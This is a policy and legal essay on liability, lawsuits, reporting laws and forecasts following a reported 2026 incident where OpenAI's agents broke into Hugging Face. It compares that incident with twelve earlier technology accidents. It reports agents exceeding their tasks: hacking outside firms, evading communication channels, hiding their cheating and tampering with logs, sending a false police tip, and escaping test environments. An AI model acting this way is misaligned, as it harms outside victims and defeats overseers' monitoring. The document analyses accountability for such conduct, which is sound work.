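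The word "implicit" also matters, because it probably covers the message to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had not forbidden its model to fill in forms, but any reasonable operator would object to an invented tip about a murder.

Many of the recommended precautions match failures in the summer's tests. The agencies advise companies to:

- restrict communication between agents to the intended channels, which OpenAI's agents had evaded with their message board
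- limit internet access, where possible to a list of approved sites, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left it open
- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, such as the one that gave Claude internet access
- create a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident.

The definition is weaker on severity. It requires the agent to take a "significant" action, but the agencies left a common severity score for future work. They asked each organisation to set its own criteria, so a company that doesn't want to report an incident can decide it was insignificant.

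### Why the hacking law may not apply

A prosecutor who wanted to charge somebody over the Hugging Face break-in would probably look first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In the Morris case, the appeals court held that the Act required intent to gain unauthorised access, but not intent to cause damage. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The Justice Department also tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

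Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession. American law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, but this leaves a gap for AI agents because software is not an employee. Ohm thinks victims and regulators may still be able to use civil law, including state negligence and product liability claims and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. He still wants Congress to act, because he expects existing law to produce "a lot of confusing case law".

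Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, is more doubtful about the CFAA. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told Johnson. He was also unsure that changing the Act would help, because laws like it are supposed to be neutral between technologies. His first point is especially credible because he helped write the department's policy on when not to prosecute security researchers. His second is less persuasive, because Congress could, without mentioning AI, punish anyone who recklessly runs a program that breaks into other people's computers. It did something similar in 1994 for people who send out harmful programs.

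Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks prosecutors may have an argument even under the current Act. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known they would. After a second, third or fourth case, he argues, "we can't say that anymore", so a company that lets it happen again is acting knowingly. On that reasoning, the hardest incidents to excuse are those that began after OpenAI's announcement, including AISI's, which started four days later, and most of Anthropic's visa applications.

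After repeated incidents, a company knows that its agents may break into other systems, but it doesn't necessarily intend any particular break-in, just as an airline knows that some flights will be late without intending any particular delay. A company that keeps running agents after several public break-ins might be reckless. Recklessness about damage is enough for some offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a prosecutor must still prove that someone intended to gain access. Kajunju concedes that applying the Act would be complicated. His argument would be much stronger if staff had watched particular agents break out and let them continue, or if Congress lowered the intent requirement to recklessness or negligence.

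### Two lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, tried to avoid the problem by suing under state law. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," it argued, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Its complaint of 29 September combines three California laws:

1. The state's computer crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone or something to access it, without permission.
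2. A law in force since 1 January 2026 stops a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
3. The Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices if they have suffered an injury themselves.

The law on autonomy removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST must still prove that the company acted knowingly, which means showing what its staff knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI was aware of hundreds of agents running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also cites OpenAI's decision to take the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restart the tests two days later. If a court believes OpenAI's account that its managers had not grasped the warnings, the company will appear to have acted carelessly rather than knowingly.

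LASST claims it was injured because its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the break-in. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in a case the state's medical association brought against an insurer. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

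A win for LASST might change little. It seeks only court orders, not damages, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through agents. Because that order would cover only knowing access, OpenAI could respond to another accident by saying it had not known about that one either.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company admitted its role. He blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). An attorney general can usually sue on the public's behalf without a personal injury, which avoids one of LASST's difficulties. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by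 its AI agents* (2026). The objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies. But OpenAI's case involved hundreds of agents and weeks of missed warnings, so a prosecutor with limited resources could reasonably start there.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, and on 28 September asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Two days later the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers.

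### Four answers to who should pay

| Approach | What would make a developer liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Announced on 1 October |
| Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft released on 7 October |
| Ohm's proposal | Its agent caused death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure | Recommendation to Congress |
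| The Trump administration's preference | Whatever existing law requires, such as negligence or a defective product | Already in force |

It is unclear whether Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, have filed their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they introduced it. But Hawley's office said only that they had "announced" it, in a press release reprinted by Targeted News Service, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes "plans" to introduce it.

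The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the CFAA. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for running an agent while knowing it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, what its agent could do. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

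This would close the gap in the CFAA, because nobody would have to prove that a person wanted the break-in. But "should have known" is a test for negligence, for which criminal law seldom imprisons people. The 2018 drone offence, for example, requires at least recklessness. The knowledge test would also exclude hardly anyone, because every leading developer now measures how well its models can hack. A developer's guilt would then depend on whether its safeguards were "reasonable", and the industry has no settled standard for that. The voluntary federal practices could become that standard, much as a court judging a doctor looks at what other careful doctors do.

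Hawley wanted developers to be liable well before the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could sue their makers (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win them, and small developers can least afford them.

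A draft proposal from Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, would go further. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, even those that had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would help victims like Hugging Face and Scott Shambaugh, who had no contract with the developer and no way to inspect its precautions. Courts would also not have to decide what a careful AI company would have done. But a developer may have little control over a business that gives an agent too much access, or over someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. If the developer pays every time, those users have less reason to be careful.

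Ohm's narrower version would reserve strict liability for the gravest harms and also let people sue developers and operators under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. This would limit the burden on developers, but none of the known incidents of 2025 and 2026 would have qualified for strict liability, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure was damaged.

The administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest way to achieve safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". According to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules. Courts can adapt old principles to new machines without predicting how the technology will develop,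 a flexibility Ohm also praised.

Bessent's argument assumes that developers are liable, but experts doubt this. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something for which a human would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent would have to pay. The CrowdStrike cases add to the doubt, because passengers got nothing in court from the software company whose mistake had grounded their flights.

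Under all four approaches, victims can still sue only if they know what happened, and at least two of the organisations Claude broke into had noticed nothing. Higher liability would make it more costly for a company to tell them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written before these incidents, describes two alternatives that might help. One gives developers immunity from lawsuits in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosures. The other pays victims from a fund, regardless of who was at fault. Immunity would reward openness but might leave victims with nothing. A fund would pay them quickly, but it would do little to deter carelessness unless riskier companies paid more into it. Requiring companies to report incidents would deal more directly with the problem of victims not knowing what happened.

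### Reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California's |
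| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | A "serious incident" |

Fischer and Presta found in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no agent incident so far has clearly met the American threshold. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

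The rule on deception comes closest to covering the events at OpenAI. METR's president told senators that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so the exemption probably would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a test and stealing a few credentials does not point to a catastrophe, though a regulator might answer that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company does point to one. The false police tip and the visa applications fall well below the law's threshold on any reading.

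In the EU, OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. The case may settle which incidents companies must report, as the Pirker case settled what counts as an "aircraft".

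None of these laws was written in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and California and New York enacted theirs in 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the attack, but its definition of an incident follows the earlier laws. The lawmakers were worried about mass casualties, so they set a high threshold that misses the smaller accidents now happening. NHTSA's order on crash reports sets a much lower threshold, which lets the agency spot a pattern before many people have died.

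Companies have had no clear duty to notify the victims of agent incidents, so they have chosen when and how to do it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of its Medicare health system, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

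### What the companies changed

AI companies have given outsiders more access since the summer. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would get access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

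This is a clear improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood's investigators had spent at OpenAI, looking only at dates the company had chosen. An assessor who is already inside might notice the equivalent of May's message board before an attack. But unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot send away, these assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo urged Congress to make embedded evaluations compulsory. His organisation stood to gain work from such a law, but voluntary access is weak protection because a company with something to hide can withdraw it.

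OpenAI also slowed the release of a model because of the break-in, according to Solender and Curi. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which is similar to what went wrong in July. No regulator had ordered the cancellation, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

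## What the cases predict for AI agents

As of early December 2026, five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it is too early to conclude that officials will keep tolerating such incidents. Only one of the twelve earlier incidents compared below led to a binding rule within five months, and none led to a fine or a sentence in that time. If agents follow the typical earlier case, the first penalty will come around January 2028 and the first binding rule around August 2028, but either date could easily be wrong by years.

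### Twelve incidents compared

The numbers in brackets are calendar months since the incident. A binding rule here means one that makes somebody answerable. The circuit breakers of June 2010 only pause trading, so they count as a first response. A penalty means a fine, a sentence, a payment to settle a government's claims or a loss of funding. Permit suspensions do not count, because officials also use them to protect the public while they investigate.

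| Incident | Harm | First response | First binding rule | First penalty | Later relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer's talk on joining DNA, June 1973 | None | Vote to alert the National Academy of Sciences (0) | NIH Guidelines, June 1976 (36) | Cline loses grant money, January 1982 (103) | Lower containment, January 1980 (79) |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers infected | Agreement to create CERT (0) | Wider damage offence, September 1994 (70) | Probation and a fine, May 1990 (18) | *Van Buren*, June 2021 (391) |
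| Gelsinger's death, September 1999 | One death | FDA agrees to share reports, November 1999 (2) | Monitoring plans for trials, March 2000 (6) | Settlements, February 2005 (65) | NIH stops reviewing individual trials, April 2019 (235) |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | About $1 trillion in value, briefly | Circuit breakers, June 2010 (1) | Market access rule, November 2010 (6) | None for the accident itself | None major |
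| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Over $460 million, mostly Knight's own | SEC chair speeds up a planned rule (0) | Regulation SCI, November 2014 (27) | $12 million, October 2013 (14) | None major |
| White House drone, January 2015 | A security lockdown | DJI's software update (0) | Registration, December 2015 (11) | None known | Struck down for hobbyists, May 2017 (28), then restored |
| Equifax, September 2017 | Data on 147 million people stolen | Hearings in Congress, October 2017 (1) | None comparable | Settlement of at least $575 million, July 2019 (22) | Not applicable |
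| Tempe crash, March 2018 | One death | Uber stops road tests (0) | Crash reporting order, June 2021 (39) | Safety driver's probation, July 2023 (64) | Looser reporting, June 2025 (87) |
| He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | Three babies with edited genes | International outcry (0) | New criminal offence, December 2020 (25) | Prison and a fine, December 2019 (13) | None known |
| Gatwick closure, December 2018 | About 140,000 passengers disrupted | Runway closed (0) | Larger no-fly zone, March 2019 (3) | None | None known |
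| Cruise collision, October 2023 | One serious injury | Permits suspended (0) | None clearly tied to it | $112,500, June 2024 (8) | Not applicable |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers crashed | Faulty file withdrawn (0) | None after 29 months | None after 29 months | Not applicable |

In every case, someone responded within two months, so a quick first response does not predict much. Five of the penalties came within 22 months, and the other three took more than five years. In the five quick cases, an existing law covered what a known person or company had done. Cline's case belongs with them if the count starts from his own breach in July 1980, which NIH punished 18 months later.

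### Which conditions mattered

Twelve hand-picked incidents cannot prove that a condition matters, but they can show that rules sometimes tighten without it. Six of the nine incidents that led to binding rules had no injured person whom campaigners could name. Arizona did not change its testing rules after Elaine Herzberg's death, even though campaigners could name her. The lack of an identifiable victim may have made inaction easier after the Equifax and CrowdStrike incidents, but those are only two cases.

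People do seem to need a concrete event before they take AI risks seriously. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that catastrophic risks became plausible to participants only after they had heard a real example. The Hugging Face story was enough to make the risks plausible, although nobody had been hurt, and conservatives became "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation.

Concealment predicts who gets punished better than it predicts whether the rules change. It can delay a rule, as when the UCSF researchers' breach stayed secret until Congress was losing interest. All of Cruise's financial penalties were for what it told officials or left out, and the Gelsinger settlements were over alleged false statements. The first penalty for an agent incident may therefore be for a false or incomplete report rather than a break-in. The EU's AI Office is already investigating what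 OpenAI reported to it.

Repeated incidents helped bring about drone registration and the crash reporting order. But repeated incidents can also come to seem normal. Companies had been losing personal data for years before the Equifax breach, and Congress still has not passed a general law on securing it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several AI incidents that drew little response before July 2026. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to help breach nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

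The essay suggests that the July incidents got more attention partly because the AI companies stressed their importance. That is a plausible reason why the Mythos escape got less attention, since it closely resembled the July incidents. It explains less about the Mexican case, where a human criminal directed the attack and it was already clear under existing law whom to blame.

Whether a law or agency already covered the activity best fits the record of which incidents led to binding rules. In all nine cases that led to one, some public body already had authority over the activity. CrowdStrike had no such regulator and has faced neither a rule nor a penalty. Equifax falls in between, since the FTC could investigate it but not fine it for a first violation. The pattern also fits the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, helped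 by an international agency that already had the experts to draft them.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly on AI when it has the power. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later. Still, the CrowdStrike case is the only evidence that the lack of an agency prevents a rule.

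A ready proposal speeds things up if one body can adopt it. The SEC finished the market access rule six months after the flash crash, but Congress took 70 months after the Morris worm to pass changes resembling a bill that was older than the worm. AI agents have no shortage of proposals:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a bill introduced on 25 June, before the break-in.
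- A 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require regular audits by licensed outsiders, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.
- A House bill to let the government shut down risky models was public two days after OpenAI's admission, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported.

This resembles the aftermath of Equifax, when rival proposals blocked one another.

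Organised opposition stopped the recombinant DNA bills and Regulation AT, but rules come more easily when an industry wants them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation leaders championed because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. Some AI leaders now hold similar views. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome safety requirements, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said development needed to slow down, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The White House may be a bigger obstacle than the industry. Its June order on AI ruled out mandatory licensing, and Roll Call reported that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House.

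If existing authority matters most, states and the EU should act before Congress does. California has already done so to some extent. By September, its governor had signed two laws on auditing AI, neither of which includes a kill switch (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*). One requires a state agency to designate organisations that can assess new models, and the other sets up a register of auditors.

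### Counting forward from July 2026

The nine lags to a binding rule are 3, 6, 6, 11, 25, 27, 36, 39 and 70 months. Counted from July 2026, the median lag of 25 months ends in August 2028. The shortest ends in October 2026, which has already passed, and the longest ends in May 2032.

Leaving out Equifax, because its rules barely changed, the seven lags to a penalty are 8, 13, 14, 18, 64, 65 and 103 months. Counting from July 2026, the median lag of 18 months would put a penalty in January 2028, with a range of March 2027 to February 2035.

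| Cases counted | Median lag to a binding rule | Date | Median lag to a penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that had the response, without Equifax | 25 months | August 2028 | 18 months | January 2028 |
| The same, dropping the one case that makes the date earliest | 18 months | January 2028 | 16 months | November 2027 |
| The same, dropping the one case that makes the date latest | 26 months | September 2028 | 41 months | December 2029 |
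| All twelve, treating a missing response as later than all the others | 31.5 months | Early 2029 | 64.5 months | Late 2031 |

The predicted date for a binding rule is fairly robust, but the predicted date for a penalty depends heavily on which cases are included. No case falls between 22 and 64 months, so adding or removing one or two cases moves the median across that gap.

A federal rule will probably take longer than the median. Excluding the rules after Gatwick and He Jiankui, which were British and Chinese, the median is 27 months, or October 2028. Agencies made six of the seven remaining American rules, with a median of 19 months. Congress made the seventh, after 70 months. No federal agency has authority over AI agents comparable to the SEC's over brokers, so a binding federal rule seems more likely in 2029 or later than in 2028, unless a much worse incident happens first. A penalty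 is plausible in 2027 or 2028, because California has already sued and the EU has opened an investigation.

### Published forecasts and research on warning shots

Four of the ten American incidents (40%) led to a binding federal rule within 30 months, the time from July 2026 to the end of the current presidential term in January 2029. Forecasters have been somewhat more sceptical. In August 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks on AI models by January 2029 at 35% (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). An index by a user of the site, sandman (2025), had the figure at 25% that autumn. The gap is not surprising, because these forecasts are older than the agent incidents of 2026 and a mandatory safety check is stricter than a duty to report.

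For 2026 alone, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21%, with 820 forecasters, in a snapshot from late June or after. Manifold's play-money market on the same question, with the same title, stood at 26%. A measure counts only if it imposes a new safety requirement on private companies because of a model's general capabilities. Mandatory incident reporting would qualify, unlike the voluntary accord of September. Another Manifold market, on whether there would be some American reporting requirement by 2028, stood at 83%, but very few people had traded in it.

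Experts interviewed or surveyed about policy are no more hopeful about Congress. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that comprehensive federal measures seemed unlikely within five to ten years, and recommend concentrating on steps that do not need the federal government. Sceptical forecasters have been right before: the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* ended with a forecast of 1% for a law before 2026, and none passed.

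People who worry about human extinction from AI often discuss "warning shots", smaller disasters that might persuade governments to act in time. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that, to work, such an event must happen early enough, be vivid, sudden and surprising, and be clearly due to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development rather than towards it, and a workable policy must be ready. The essay applies most of these tests to pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that an effective warning shot may never happen.

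That conclusion depends on a very high standard, because the essay's proposed response is a halt to the development of more capable general AI. The standard for a reporting duty is much lower. The Hugging Face break-in was sudden, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, but the incident was less effective at turning people against AI. Even Hugging Face's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed open models without restrictions.

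In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern raised the more basic objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since one person can see a warning where another sees an easily fixed bug. Birkland makes the same allowance by including "potential" in the term "potential focusing event". Even a clear warning can lead to a bad response, and *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the handling of COVID as an example.

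Lack of public support is not what is delaying a rule. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% preferred minimal regulation. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But survey support does not show that voters will punish politicians who do not regulate AI.

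### Why tolerance ends in steps

Each step on the scale needs a different decision-maker and a different amount of proof. A company can apologise or change its tests in a day. A regulator that issues permits can suspend them within weeks, but a court needs evidence of what a particular person did or knew, and a legislature needs a majority.

| Step | Where AI agents stood in early December 2026 |
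|---|---|
| Apology | Reached in July 2025, when Replit apologised |
| Voluntary restraint | Reached, through changes to testing and the White House accord |
| Duty to report or register | Partly reached in California and the EU, for graver harm than most agents have caused |
| Duty of care with penalties | General law only, with California's lawsuit undecided |
| Liability to victims | No known award by a court |
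| Prior approval or ban | Used briefly against two Anthropic models in June 2026, but not over an agent incident |
| Personal criminal liability | Proposed in Congress |

Six companies signed the accord, which also commits them to board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

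Tolerance also ends sooner for people whom existing rules cover. NIH could impose rules on scientists it funded but not on companies. The FAA regulated commercial drone pilots years before hobbyists, and prosecutors in Arizona charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber.

Businesses that use agents may lose the defense that harm was unforeseeable even before Congress passes a new law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. Under negligence law, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens does not. A business that gave an agent unlimited access to its customers' data could not therefore claim that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. If courts accept this argument, each new incident tightens the standard, and a company that made the same mistake in 2027 as Replit's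 customer did in July 2025 would have a weaker defense.

Developers will soon face a stricter rule in Europe, where the EU's new product liability law applies from 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that producers will be strictly liable even for defects that arise from what a system learns after deployment. If a producer withholds technical evidence after a court orders its disclosure, the court can presume a defect. But the law compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

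### How AI agents differ from the earlier cases

AI companies release new models every few months, so a rule that takes 25 months could arrive several generations late. Passing it may not be enough either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of which incidents count was still not settled. If an AI agent law passed in August 2028 and met the same delay, companies might not know what to report until 2032.

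Geopolitics also matters more for AI agents than it did for most earlier technologies. Martin cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asked what sort of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face. An incident like that would probably lead to sanctions or export controls rather than rules about who pays for the damage.

The July break-in also strengthened the case for building more AI, while Herzberg's death gave nobody a similar reason to want more self-driving cars. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones.

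*AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that a human who carried out the July attack would have committed a felony, but no human intended it. That lack of intent will probably delay criminal penalties more than other rules. After the flash crash, prosecutors convicted a trader who had meant to deceive others, but the market access rule did not depend on anyone's intent.

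Martin thinks owners should be held responsible for what their agents do in any case. He notes that Western governments blamed North Korea and Russia for two cyberattacks in 2017 that spread much further than either country had intended. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because North Korea and Russia had chosen to attack someone, and an agent's owner may not have.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the biggest problem for the analogy between AI agents and earlier technologies. Nearly all the earlier rules worked by putting pressure on someone officials could find. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents in the six months before and after major events. Car companies paused quickly after fatal crashes. Releases of new generative AI models had a significant effect on deepfake incidents, but no comparable self-restraint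 followed, because the people making deepfakes were scattered and anonymous. Agents running on downloaded models could easily follow the same pattern.

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models. He told Kahn and Forlini that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them," so governments might then have to provide cyber defence themselves. Restrictions would also do little about models people have already downloaded.

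### Welcome the accidents, or make developers pay?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that society should expect and even welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people manage them. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon such systems, but the Foundation thinks society can accept the less harmful failures and learn from them. The Morris worm was one of these, because it was a domestic accident with an author whose motives people could understand, and it led to CERT.

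The essay therefore recommends networks of people who can respond quickly when agents misbehave, and warns that these networks must be built faster than they were after the Morris worm. It also warns that banning categories of experiments would slow progress without making anyone safer.

The case for response capacity is strong because a good response team helps the victim whoever the attacker is, even a foreign intelligence service that will not disclose its attacks or pay damages. A response network could also alert victims who have not noticed an attack, like some of those Claude reached.

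The case for *welcoming* accidents is weaker. Morris's worm led to a conviction as well as to CERT, so it does not show that response capacity can replace accountability. An accident is also useful only if people learn from it. OpenAI had failed to act on warnings since May, and AISI ran its own unmonitored test even after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders bore the risk even though the lesson was already available.

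The main alternative is strict liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an escaped agent to a chemical that leaks into a river, for which UK law can hold a manufacturer strictly liable. It suggests strict liability criminal offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours keeping fault-based rules for many cases, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how people and the AI interacted is unavailable. Victims of agent incidents often lack this evidence because the developer holds the records.

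*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects, with good reason, that holding someone responsible deters nothing if they could not practicably have prevented the harm. That may be true of some future incidents, but in the summer's tests AISI and Anthropic could have taken precautions that they turned to only afterwards. AISI promised to monitor every test in real time and to be able to stop the agents, and Anthropic built a tool that automatically blocks escape attempts.

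Strict liability also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents, so it would need to come with a duty to report them and a serious penalty for hiding them, like the one Cruise received.

The Foundation mainly opposes bans, so its proposal is compatible with a narrow form of strict liability. Developers could have to pay outsiders' costs whenever an agent escapes from a test, because they choose the test, control the environment and keep the logs. This would cost them little now, since the known damage is small, and it would give them a reason to improve their controls before the damage grows. Strict *criminal* liability is much harder to justify, because courts could convict people who had taken every reasonable precaution. If an agent runs on a downloaded model, there may be nobody to sue, so the victim would depend mainly on the kind of response team the Foundation wants.
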